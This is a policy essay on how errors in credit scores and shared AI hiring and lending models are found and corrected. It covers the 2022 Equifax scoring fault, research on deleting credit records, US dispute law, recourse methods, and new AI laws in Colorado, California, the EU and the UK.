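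Equifax contacted lenders itself after a scoring fault in 2022. On 17 March it changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores, and some models began working out facts such as late payments from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB says that more than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low before Equifax fixed the fault on 8 April, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Their credit files were accurate throughout, so anyone who ordered a copy after a refusal would have found nothing to dispute.

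That summer Equifax told the affected lenders and insurers about the error and offered to reimburse them if they gave customers the price that a correct score would have earned. Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*, which carries the New York Attorney General's announcement, reports that "dozens" of companies did so. It doesn't give the number Equifax contacted, so the share that did so is unknown. But dozens of companies is few compared with the more than 77,000 people in New York alone whose scores the fault lowered.

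The offer also covered only prices, so it could not help people whom lenders had refused. Nydia Jenkins of Florida says Equifax's mistake took 130 points off her credit score and lost her a car loan, and that the loan she took instead cost $150 more a month, according to The Independent. Over five years that would come to $9,000. Her lawsuit argued that Equifax could not undo such harm just by updating credit reports, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against Equifax Over Glitch*.

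To settle the litigation, Equifax, which denies breaking the law, agreed in August 2026 to pay $100 million to people whose reported scores or data were wrong because of the fault (*Class Settlement Agreement and Release*, 2026). Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) puts their number at about four million and gives the date of the final hearing as 22 January 2027, almost five years after the fault.

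Before lawyers' fees and other costs, each person will get at most $25 if everyone claims, or $250 if one in ten does. Someone who lost a loan gets the same share as someone whose score moved by a point, and the payments don't reopen any application.

### When a record disappears for every lender at once

Three policy changes show what corrections could achieve if they reached everyone, and how that might harm other people. Each removed a record from the shared files for everyone who used them.

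In Sweden, a default triggers a warning flag on a person's credit report, which many employers check. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) studies a change in when the flag disappears. Until October 2003, Swedish credit registries deleted defaults on 31 December of the third year after the default. From then on, they deleted each one exactly three years after recording it. Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2000 carried the flag for three years and eight months, until the rule changed, while someone who defaulted on 1 February 2001 carried it for three years. The change made little or no difference to people who defaulted late in the year, so the researchers could use them to control for general economic trends.

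The sample consisted of people who had borrowed from pawnshops. Those whose flag disappeared early were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a job that year. Bos and colleagues estimate that removing the flag a year sooner raised annual wages by about $1,000, four times the increase in borrowing. At that rate, the three months or more that a failed dispute and a complaint to the CFPB can take would cost such a person about $250 in pay.

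The evidence suggests that people found work because employers' checks no longer showed their defaults, rather than because borrowing became easier. Banks in Sweden can see how many defaults someone has, while employers see only whether there are any. Once the flag disappeared, banks lent more only to people who had had many defaults. But the gain in jobs was about the same for people with few defaults as for people with many, so employers had apparently treated one default the same as several.

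The study did not show whether other applicants lost the jobs that these people gained. Its results may also not carry over to the United States, where *Bad credit, no problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2017) found no average effect on employment from removing bankruptcy flags. But those flags were seven to ten years old, and employers may care less about old financial trouble than recent trouble.

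Chile went further in 2012 and made its credit bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. Andres Liberman, Christopher Neilson, Luis Opazo and Seth Zimmerman estimated how the deletion changed the losses banks would expect from each borrower, then compared borrowing before and after. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, while those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell 3.5%, because the people who now looked riskier had accounted for most of it.

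The main losers were poorer people with clean records and short borrowing histories, because banks could no longer tell them apart from defaulters. Zimmerman said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help."

The United States had a milder version in 2017, when the credit bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who never had such records, credit shifted away from groups in which the records had been common.

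All three changes mostly removed true information, whereas a correction removes a false record. A lender that learns Pruitt never owed the $2,300 can judge her better and has no reason to charge anyone else more. The Swedish result therefore suggests how much a person may gain from a correction that reaches everyone, including employers. The losses in Chile point to the risk of a different remedy, in which an AI vendor responds to complaints by deleting a useful fact about everybody. That might hurt applicants who resemble the people the vendor was trying to help.

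### What an AI vendor's repair would reach

A vendor that runs a shared model on its own servers can repair it for all its customers in an afternoon. A credit bureau can't do the same for a false debt, because other companies hold copies of it. But some wrong results would remain even after the vendor repaired the model.

| What remains wrong | Why the repair misses it | What would reach it |
|---|---|---|
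| An older version that some deployers still use | The vendor repaired only the current version | A date on which the vendor switches the old version off |
| A copy on a deployer's own computers | The vendor can't change it | A recall notice to every customer |
| A stored score or profile | Deployers read the stored result without running the model again | Rescoring everyone whom the faulty version scored |
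| A past refusal | Nobody asks the model about that application again | A duty to reopen the decision |

Deployers have good reasons to keep an older version. A bank may have spent months testing it, and an update can introduce new faults. Equifax's 2022 fault began with a code change that immediately affected every lender buying those scores. A vendor should therefore run a repaired model on a sample of past applications before releasing it, and give deployers a few weeks to test it. The CFPB's order requires Equifax to review any change likely to affect people's files and to monitor the results.

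Stored scores are easy to overlook when fixing an error. Pymetrics reused applicants' game results for 330 days, so if the games had recorded reaction times wrongly, bad results could have stayed in use for months after the fault was fixed. Similarly, Equifax's duplicated debts stayed in people's files for months after engineers had fixed the code.

### Reopening past decisions

A duty to reopen would work like a product recall. Once a vendor confirmed a fault, it would have to find the people affected, and deployers would have to offer them a new decision.

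The vendor would need a log of each decision, with the applicant's data, the model version and settings, the score and the date. Equifax identified the people in its settlement by comparing the faulty scores with what they would have been without the fault. But a changed score doesn't always mean a changed decision, and only the deployer knows where its cut-off was. Suppose a model marked down people with gaps in their employment, and ten employers used it on 40,000 applications, 6,000 of them from people with gaps. Rescoring those 6,000 might raise most of their scores but lift only 450 people above their employer's cut-off. The employers would then need to write to 450 people rather than 40,000.

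Language models complicate this, because the same model can give different answers to the same application. The vendor could run each application several times through the old and repaired versions, and reopen the cases where the usual answer changed. It would have to keep the old version after deployers stopped using it.

Someone also needs to be able to contact the applicants. The employer normally has their contact details, while the vendor may have only a reference number. The Equifax settlement is a useful template. It requires Equifax to hand over the latest email and postal addresses in its records, the settlement administrator to search for missing ones, and a reminder to go out after 60 days. Each person gets a code for making a claim, and a rejection letter could include a similar single-use code.

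A short time limit on corrections would miss faults that take years to surface, but a long one would force companies to keep detailed records on millions of people they rejected. Those records would be a security risk, since an earlier breach at Equifax exposed data on 147 million people, according to Gibbs Mura. Credit law's two-year window for notifying employers of a correction might be a reasonable start for jobs, and for loans too, because refused borrowers may still be paying for a worse loan. The deadline for acting on a fault should be much shorter than that window. People in the Equifax settlement have had to wait more than four years, but vendors should have perhaps 30 days to tell deployers, and deployers another 30 to contact applicants.

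Reopening decisions would help borrowers most. A lender can usually make a new offer to someone it wrongly refused, though based on the current interest rate and the person's current income. An employer can't give away a job someone else now holds, but it could put the applicant straight through to interviews for the next similar vacancy. A landlord could do the same with the next vacant flat.

The main objection is that vendors would stop looking for faults if finding one meant reopening thousands of decisions. The law could reduce that temptation by requiring regular tests and penalising vendors that delayed reporting a known fault more heavily than those that reported it quickly. Deployers would also need a firm duty to reopen affected decisions. When Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that lowered their customers' rates, only dozens of companies did so.

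## Can a challenge reach the model itself?

A vendor can reopen past decisions only after somebody has found the fault behind them. People can find a false debt in a credit file because they can order the file and compare it with their own records. A fault in the scoring formula is much harder for an applicant to see, and credit law has no procedure for disputing it.

### Why a dispute stops at the file

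Section 1681i of the U.S. Code lets a person dispute an "item of information contained in a consumer's file". The Act defines the file as what the bureau has "recorded and retained" about them. A bureau usually calculates a score when a lender orders one, and § 1681g(f)(6) does not require it to keep the score afterwards. A score that the bureau never stores can hardly be an item in the file.

Even if the bureau stores the score, it can leave the score out of the file it shows the person. Section 1681g(a)(1)(B) of the U.S. Code exempts "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors relating to the consumer". People can request a credit score separately and receive up to four key factors with it, but seeing a score does not entitle them to contest it.

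The exemption from handling disputes about another company's score does not cover a bureau that "develops or modifies" the score. Albanese notes that the three nationwide bureaus jointly developed VantageScore, a rival to FICO. They may therefore be unable to rely on the exemption for that score. Even so, an applicant would gain little, because § 1681i would still cover only items in the file.

The word "predictors" could matter outside credit. If Kistler and Bhaumik persuade the court that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, applicants could order their files and dispute a wrong job title, but Eightfold could argue that the match score is a predictor and leave it out. If the score itself counts as a report, applicants would still see it in the copy that an employer must give them before rejecting them. An applicant could then learn that she had scored 2.5 out of 5, but she would have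 no way to challenge the formula.

Stored inferences may be an exception. If a vendor's model infers that an applicant has little interest in managing people, and the vendor records and retains that conclusion in her profile, she could argue that it is an inaccurate item of information. The vendor would probably answer that an inference is another kind of predictor, and she would also need evidence of her interests.

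### Factual errors and legal errors

Some courts narrow the right further, even for items in the file, by requiring a bureau to investigate factual errors but letting it leave legal questions to a judge. Other courts reject that distinction and ask whether someone could check the disputed information objectively and easily.

| Case | What the person disputed | What the appeals court decided |
|---|---|---|
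| *DeAndrade v. Trans Union* (First Circuit, 2008) | Whether a mortgage on his home was valid | This is a legal question that a bureau does not have to resolve |
| *Denan v. Trans Union* (Seventh Circuit, 2020) | Whether state law made payday loans void | Only a court can settle whether a loan is valid |
| *Mader v. Experian* (Second Circuit, 2023) | Whether bankruptcy had wiped out a student loan | The law was too unsettled for the bureau to verify the answer readily |
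| *Sessa v. Trans Union* (Second Circuit, 2023) | Whether she owed a large final payment on a leased car | Legal disputes have no exemption, and the trial court must ask whether the error was readily verifiable |
| *Roberts v. Carter-Young* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Whether she owed a former landlord for damage | The same rule applies to a furnisher's investigation |

The practical argument for excusing bureaus is that staff who spend a few minutes on each dispute can't work out whether a loan breaks a state's interest cap, and a wrong guess would either delete a valid debt or endorse an invalid one.

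The distinction between factual and legal disputes is easy to abuse, though, because almost any dispute about a debt has a legal side. Whether Joan Pruitt opened the store card is a question of fact, but whether she owes the $2,300 is a question of law. A bureau that may ignore legal disputes has a reason to call hers legal. The Second Circuit's test is harder to exploit. In *Sessa*, for example, someone could have checked the disputed debt by reading the lease.

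Furnishers have less excuse than bureaus because they hold the contract and can ask their own lawyers. In *Gross v. CitiMortgage* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a mortgage company had to consider whether an Arizona law had cancelled a homeowner's debt after foreclosure. The Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the disagreement.

A complaint that a model gives too much weight to gaps in employment fits neither category, because the applicant agrees that the gap exists and does not claim that any law forbids the weighting. Lawmakers who wanted vendors to investigate such complaints would do better to borrow the Second Circuit's test, because some model faults are easy to verify. In his slides on contesting a credit model, Bellovin suggests entering the applicant's data again to see whether the result changes. He also asks whether the vendor keeps retraining the model, since it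 may then be impossible to rerun the application on the version used on the day of the refusal.

Rerunning an application would reveal a mistyped income or a crashed calculation, but not whether the model treats employment gaps too harshly, because the model would treat the gap the same way again. Checking that requires results for many people. Bellovin's list of what a challenger might want to know includes where the training data came from, whether it represents immigrants and rural borrowers, and how often the lender's staff overrule the model. Credit law does not give a refused applicant any of this information.

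### When every entry is true

A credit score can be wrong about someone whose file contains no false information. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used credit records on about 50 million Americans to compare scores with whether borrowers later defaulted. The scores predicted default 5% to 10% less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers. These borrowers more often have thin files, with few accounts or a short history, which limits how accurate their scores can be.

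An unprejudiced lender may refuse good borrowers in one group more often than in another. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 80 of whom will repay. A score marks each applicant high or low, and the lender lends only where it expects at least 90% of borrowers to repay.

| | People with long files | People with thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers with a high mark | 76 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
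| Bad borrowers with a high mark | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Share of high marks who will repay | 97% | 88% |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, but the lender accepts everyone with a high mark in the first group and nobody in the second. It refuses all 80 good borrowers with thin files, including 56 who had high marks.

None of those 80 people has anything to dispute. The law lets people challenge the "completeness" of an item, such as a loan entry that omits the final payment, but the account that would have helped these 80 people is not an item in their files. The dispute process therefore can't correct a thin file, even though the missing facts are a fault in the data.

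Changing the formula wouldn't help much either. Blattner and Nelson found that most of the noise came from the limited information in the files and little from poorly fitted models, so a lender that adopted a more sophisticated score would still have too little information. More data could help. If rent records allowed the score to mark 70 of the 80 good borrowers high and only 5 of the 20 bad ones, 93% of those marked high would repay, and the lender would accept them. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged groups and others.

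This weakens the case for relying on challenges, even challenges to the model. If an applicant with little credit history complained, the vendor might investigate and truthfully report that the facts were right and that the model was as accurate as its data allowed. The better remedy is to let applicants add information, such as a year of bank statements. This would give good borrowers a way to improve their chances, though some would still lose out.

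### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

In computer science, recourse means a change that a person could make to turn a model's rejection into an approval. Research on it grew out of a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* proposed that companies tell people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have produced a better result. An algorithm can search for this change by trying nearby values of the model's inputs to find the closest ones that lead to approval.

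Suppose a lender scores applicants using only two facts. It multiplies their years of credit history by four, subtracts the percentage of their card limits they have used, and accepts anyone who scores at least 12. An applicant with ten years of history who has used 56% of her limits scores 40 − 56 = −16, which is 28 points short.

To find the closest accepted point, the algorithm needs a way to compare years with percentages. Suppose it treats five years of history as equal to 20 percentage points of balances, because applicants typically differ by about that much on each. The closest point is then 13.5 years of history and balances of 42%, which gives exactly 12. This doesn't help someone who needs a loan now, because she would have to wait three and a half years to build that history. If the algorithm may change only her balances, the advice is to pay them down to 28%.

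Another applicant has two years of history and balances at 10%. He scores 8 − 10 = −2, so he is 14 points short and closer to acceptance than the first applicant. But paying off his cards completely would raise his score only to 8, so nothing he can do this year will get him the loan.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), by Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, covers simple additive formulas of this kind. Given a list of what people can and can't change, its method either finds the easiest set of changes that would change the decision or proves that none exists.

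More complex models need another approach. *Prediction Without Preclusion* (2024), by Avni Kothari, Bogdan Kulynych, Tsui-Wei Weng and Ustun, describes a method that lists every combination of inputs a person could reach and runs the model on each. For the second applicant, it would try every balance from 0% to 100% and get 101 refusals. Because the method needs only the model's outputs, an outside auditor could use it without seeing the formula.

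*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng, Ustun and Udell, 2025) goes further for additive formulas, with a method that searches for whole groups of people whom the formula will refuse whatever they do, including people who don't appear in the lender's data. In the example, that group is everyone with less than three years of history, since even with no balances they score below 12. A vendor could run such a search before selling the model and tell lenders what it found.

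Reason codes do not reveal whether someone has recourse. The second applicant's letter might cite his high balances, one of the two things that lowered his score, and he might spend months paying them off without changing the decision. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2025), Seung Hyun Cheon and colleagues, including Ustun, found that common explanation methods often highlight facts that the person could not change to get a different decision.

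Following the advice can also fail. If the first applicant pays down her cards with a new loan, a model that considers more factors may count the loan against her. The lender may also replace the formula before she finishes paying.

Recourse still takes the model's formula as correct and shows people how to satisfy it, so it does not challenge the model itself. For Kyle Behm, the smallest change would have been a different answer about his moods, which would have meant lying. The absence of recourse does not prove a fault either, because borrowers with two years of history may well default more often.

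The importance of a lending formula's three-year minimum for credit history depends on how many lenders use the formula. An applicant rejected by one lender could apply to others if they weighed credit history differently. When every lender uses the same formula, nobody with a shorter history can borrow anywhere, and a regulator could reasonably ask the vendor to justify the minimum.

### Two faults that hit huge numbers of people

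Credit reporting had two faults within two years that each affected everyone in a large group. Disputes did little to repair either, though such faults should be the easiest for disputes to expose.

The 2020 student loan error was a fault in the data. In May, Great Lakes wrongly reported that millions of borrowers had chosen to defer their loans, and their credit scores fell. The official who ran the federal student loan programme called the reporting an error, according to Albanese.

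Borrowers seem to have noticed first, because many could check their scores online and the drop was sudden. Great Lakes appears to have begun correcting its reports within weeks, though there seems to be no published date for the last correction. In principle, every borrower could have disputed the entry, but Great Lakes had one mistake to fix, and sending the bureaus new data for everyone was far quicker than answering disputes one at a time. Complaints mattered mainly as a sign of the problem. The CFPB noted that many of the complaints it received that year were about the drop.

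Smaller errors of the same kind drew less attention. Government records released later showed that several other loan servicers had misreported suspended payments in tens of thousands of undisclosed cases. By May 2021, when Albanese was writing, no federal or state regulator appeared to have taken enforcement action over these errors. It probably helped the Great Lakes borrowers that so many of them were affected at once.

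Equifax's 2022 scoring fault was in its calculations, and its own staff dealt with it before the public heard about it. According to the CFPB, the company had put test code on a live server. The early dates below come from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement in which Equifax denied wrongdoing. The date lenders first heard about the fault comes from an industry source quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

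| Date in 2022 | Event | Days since the change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Equifax changes the code | 0 |
| 22 March | Equifax starts investigating | 5 |
| 6 April | Equifax partly fixes the fault | 20 |
| 8 April | Equifax fully fixes it | 22 |
| About 20 May | Equifax first tells lenders | 64 |
| 27 May | The trade press reports the fault | 71 |
| 4 August | Equifax publishes advice for consumers | 140 |

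No public account seems to explain what prompted the investigation on 22 March. Disputes are unlikely to have prompted it, since five days is too short for many refused applicants to receive a letter, let alone object to it. Staff or a lender may have noticed an odd run of scores.

An applicant could hardly have spotted the fault, because the credit file itself was accurate. The errors arose as Equifax's code calculated the score and worked out inputs such as the number of recent credit applications and the age of the oldest account. The same industry source said that about 88% of the mortgage scores from the server were unaffected and that fewer than 1% moved by more than 20 points.

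Under credit law, a complaint could even have gone to the wrong company. If the score was a FICO score, Equifax could have treated it as another company's product and given the applicant FICO's address, although FICO's formula was working properly and Equifax had supplied the wrong inputs. The applicant might have argued that Equifax had "modified" the score and so lost the exemption, but only if she knew about the fault.

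In its August statement, Equifax (2022) advised people who thought the fault had affected them to contact their lender. It had already sent lenders updated scores, so they could have checked. But people had to suspect a problem first, because Equifax was not notifying them individually. Lawmakers criticised the company for not notifying people and for its delay in telling lenders, according to Senator Warren's office (2022). Equifax said its initial analysis showed that only a small number of people might have received a different decision.

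The applicants who sued had more success with the duty of accuracy in § 1681e(b) than they could have had with disputes. Equifax argued that the duty does not cover credit scores, but Judge Leigh Martin May let the claim of a wilful breach go ahead (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). Equifax had relied on cases about scores that bureaus reported correctly but that people found misleading, whereas here it had miscalculated the scores. Judge May also thought that Equifax's own data might show which applicants the error had harmed.

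The judge's distinction limits how much the ruling can help people whom a shared model misjudges. The ruling helps when a vendor's system doesn't work as the vendor designed it to. A thin-file borrower, or someone in Behm's position, would be complaining about a score that the system had calculated as designed.

May also dismissed the plaintiffs' request for an order making Equifax tell each person what it had misreported and to whom. She held that Congress had given agencies, not private plaintiffs, a general power to seek such orders under the Act. Maatman and colleagues report that she dismissed a negligence claim too, because Equifax did not owe the applicants the duty that claim required under Georgia law. People could therefore sue for money over the fault, but could not use that suit to make the company tell the other people affected.

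### What 200 deployers could see together

A vendor could notice faults like these sooner by combining disputes from all its deployers. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20% of qualified people in a small group and 5% of other qualified people. Two hundred deployers use the model, and each sees 50 qualified members of the group a year. Of the people the model wrongly refuses, 4% dispute the decision.

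| In one year | One deployer | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants from the group | 50 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly refused at the normal 5% | 2.5 | 500 |
| Wrongly refused at 20% | 10 | 2,000 |
| Disputes expected at the normal 5% | 0.1 | 20 |
| Disputes expected at 20% | 0.4 | 80 |

About two-thirds of the deployers would receive no dispute from the group all year, and those that received one would have no reason to think it unusual. But the vendor would expect 20 disputes over three months, compared with 5 if there were no fault. If it investigated whenever it received 12 or more in that time, it would catch the fault about 98% of the time. Without the fault, this threshold would produce a false alarm in about one three-month period in 180.

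This calculation works only if the disputes reach the vendor. Rejected applicants will usually write to the employer, which may answer them without telling the vendor. If only 50 of the 200 deployers passed disputes on, the vendor would receive 20 in a year, the same number it would expect from a healthy model if every deployer reported. A contract or a law would have to require deployers to report disputes to the vendor.

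They would also have to describe disputes in the same way. The CFPB found that the descriptions Equifax offered people who disputed online matched fewer than a quarter of its internal codes, and that the company's procedures steered staff towards a few generic codes. Nobody can find patterns in disputes if the code records only that somebody thinks the decision is wrong.

Changes in record-keeping can also be mistaken for real changes. The share of complaints for which TransUnion confirmed an earlier dispute rose from about 5% to 30% in 2022, according to the CFPB, although the share of consumers who reported an earlier dispute barely changed.

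The vendor should then divide the number of disputes by the number of applications, because 80 disputes would be normal if the group had sent four times as many applications as usual. Dividing by refusals would hide the fault, which raises refusals and disputes together. Eighty disputes from 2,000 wrongly refused people is 4%, and so is 20 from 500. The vendor can count applications if it runs the model on its own servers. If deployers run copies on theirs, they would have to report the number.

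The vendor also has to know who belongs to the group. Suppose there are 490,000 other qualified applicants. At a 5% error rate they would send 980 disputes, so without knowing who is in the group, the vendor would only see the total rise from 1,000 to 1,060. Chance alone would produce a total that high about one year in thirty. Lenders often don't know applicants' race or sex, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking outside mortgage lending. Vendors could estimate race from names and addresses, as regulators have done, though with some error.

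Groups that no law protects may be easier to track, because the model's inputs define them. A vendor could count disputes from people with employment gaps, thin credit files, or old phones on which they took a test. But if it checked 500 such groups every three months using the rule above, it would get about three false alarms each time, which is tolerable if someone has time to look into them.

Some groups may dispute much less than others, perhaps because their members expect rejection or fear being marked as difficult. If only 1% of the wrongly refused people in the small group disputed, the vendor would receive 20 disputes instead of 80, and the fault would again be invisible. However, the CFPB's *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (2021) found that disputes were more common in the credit files of people in mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. That may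 reflect more errors as well as more willingness to complain. The vendor could measure differences in willingness to dispute by asking a random sample of refused applicants whether they thought the decision was wrong.

People the model rightly refuses also file disputes. Suppose each deployer refuses 90 unqualified members of the group a year, and 4% of them object. That adds 720 disputes at the vendor, so the fault raises the total from 740 to 800, an increase that is easy to miss.

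The employers could recover the signal by interviewing 200 randomly chosen people who disputed a decision. About 20 of them would turn out to be qualified with the fault, compared with about 5 without it. Spread across 200 employers, the interviews would add one per employer per year.

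## What AI laws have taken from credit law, and what they leave out

Colorado, California, the European Union and the United Kingdom now have laws on automated decisions about people, and each gives people who are refused some of the rights that credit law gives borrowers. Those rights may help the person who uses them, but with a shared model it also matters whether one person's successful challenge would help the next person refused by the same model at another company. A vendor that pools challenges from all its deployers can find a faulty model far sooner than any one deployer, but only if the challenges reach it.

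### The laws and their dates

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The Act required vendors and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

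The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the replacement, SB 26-189, was introduced on 1 May, passed its final Senate vote 34 to 1 on 12 May and was signed by the governor on 14 May. The law covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. According to the law firm Finnegan, it drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining requirements are mostly notice, correction and human review.

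The state's attorney general must adopt rules by the same date. His office published a draft in August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they apply. The office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber wants businesses to have at least twelve months to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

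California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also start to bind businesses on 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes.

The EU's two relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act classes software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Its main duties for such software were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027.

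The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened that version's rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026.

### Which decisions count

If software ranks a thousand applicants and a recruiter looks only at the top fifty, a person has taken part in the decision, but no one has reviewed the other 950. Some of these laws would cover those rejections and others might not.

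Colorado's law is the broadest, applying whenever a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and it expressly includes ranking and scoring. California's law covers only tools that replace or nearly replace human decision-making. An employer can avoid California's rules if a recruiter who understands the output weighs it with other information and has the power to overrule it. California's law also exempts some kinds of data that Colorado's covers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog.

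Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The UK now defines these as decisions made without meaningful human involvement and allows them more freely, except when they rely on sensitive data such as health records.

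Vendors could easily escape Article 22 if they only had to argue that their clients make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, made that argument after a lender refused a woman credit and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete data she thought was wrong. It told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the bureau, which understood the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender would have to without understanding it.

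The court ruled only on credit scores, but its reasoning also seems to fit a vendor whose match scores determine who gets an interview. That reasoning gives European applicants a way to challenge the company that built the model, which American credit law does not. Lenders and employers could get around it by saying the score is only one factor among several.

### Notice of a refusal

Colorado's law comes closest to the refusal letter required by American credit law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a deployer to send the person a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days of a refusal. The notice must also explain how to get more information and what rights the person has.

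The Act does not expressly require reasons, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) does. It borrows credit law's rule that vague references to a company's internal standards are not enough. If the reason was a score, the refusal letter must give the score and identify the data behind it. The letter must also state any inference the tool made about the person. If information was missing, the letter must list what the deployer would need. That list could help borrowers with thin credit files, who otherwise have nothing to dispute. Under the draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain its tool's refusals would break the law. The CFPB took a similar position on lenders in the circulars it withdrew in 2025.

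The 2024 Act had conditional exemptions for some federally regulated businesses. The new Act removes them, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. But a lender that already sends the notices required by federal credit law can use the same letter to comply with both laws, as long as it also contains what Colorado requires. Under the draft's generous reading, a federal notice is enough if it adds a way to get details of the tool and an explanation of rights under Colorado law, and the lender sends it within 30 days of the decision.

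Joan Pruitt, the applicant with another woman's debt on her file, would therefore still get the ordinary reason codes. In Colorado, she would also get a link showing which model the lender used and where the data came from, and the right to ask for a human review.

The other laws don't require a comparable letter. California requires a notice before a business uses the tool, and an explanation of the result if the person asks. Under the GDPR, companies must say that they make automated decisions and explain "the logic involved", though European lenders must separately tell refused applicants which credit database they consulted. The UK requires companies to give people information about the automated decisions they make. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask a deployer for the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it, but someone has to suspect a problem before asking.

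In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what European companies must explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data, and that neither a formula nor a list of every step in the calculation would be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

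That is close to the explanation that would best help Pruitt find the false debt. The court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

### The name and version of the model

Unlike federal credit law, Colorado's Act gives people a way to find out whether several refusals came from the same model. On request, a deployer must provide the tool's name, its version number if it has one, the vendor's name, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

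The August draft makes the details fairly easy to get. They must appear as soon as the person clicks a link, without an identity check. The deployer must name each source of data, and if it bought the data from a broker, it must name the broker and the original source. A refused tenant could then find out which court or former landlord supplied a false record.

The Act still has gaps. An applicant with six rejection letters has to follow six links to compare them. The deployer owes only the details that the vendor supplied. The Act does not mention cut-offs or the instructions an employer gives a language model, and it does not require a reference to any stored test result behind the score.

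None of the other laws expressly requires a deployer to name the model and its version after a refusal. The AI Act will make vendors list most high-risk systems in a public database, but an applicant would still have to find out which system an employer used.

### Correction of data

All of these laws let people correct false information, but they differ on whether a score counts as information. Colorado's Act exempts "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. The draft rules do let people see their scores and any inferences about them.

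European regulators take a broader view. In guidelines revised in 2018, they said that the right to correction covers the score or profile as well as the data used to produce it. This right may be of limited use for challenging a model, because they also said that a prediction is not necessarily inaccurate just because it doesn't come true. If a model gives someone a 30% chance of defaulting and they repay, the estimate may still have been sound.

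Colorado's draft is at least as strong as credit law on false facts. If the deployer got a fact from somebody else and has no documents to support it, the affected person's word is enough to show it is wrong. The draft also requires the deployer to suspend the refusal, where possible, while it makes the correction.

The largest gap in credit law is that lenders have no duty to reconsider a refusal. Colorado's AI Act fills this gap. Someone who corrects their data can ask the deployer to decide again using the right data and tell them the result. The Act limits this right to what is "commercially reasonable". An employer that has filled the job could probably argue that a new decision is not, but a lender would have a much weaker argument.

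### Human review

Colorado's Act requires human reviewers to have training and the power to overturn the decision, to look at the available evidence, and not to simply defer to the tool. The August draft adds that the reviewer should not have made the original decision, that no automated tool may assist, and that the deployer must answer within 45 days.

The deployer may refuse a review if it proves that the review would not be commercially reasonable. Under the draft, a review is presumed reasonable if the harm is severe and irreversible and concerns a basic need such as housing.

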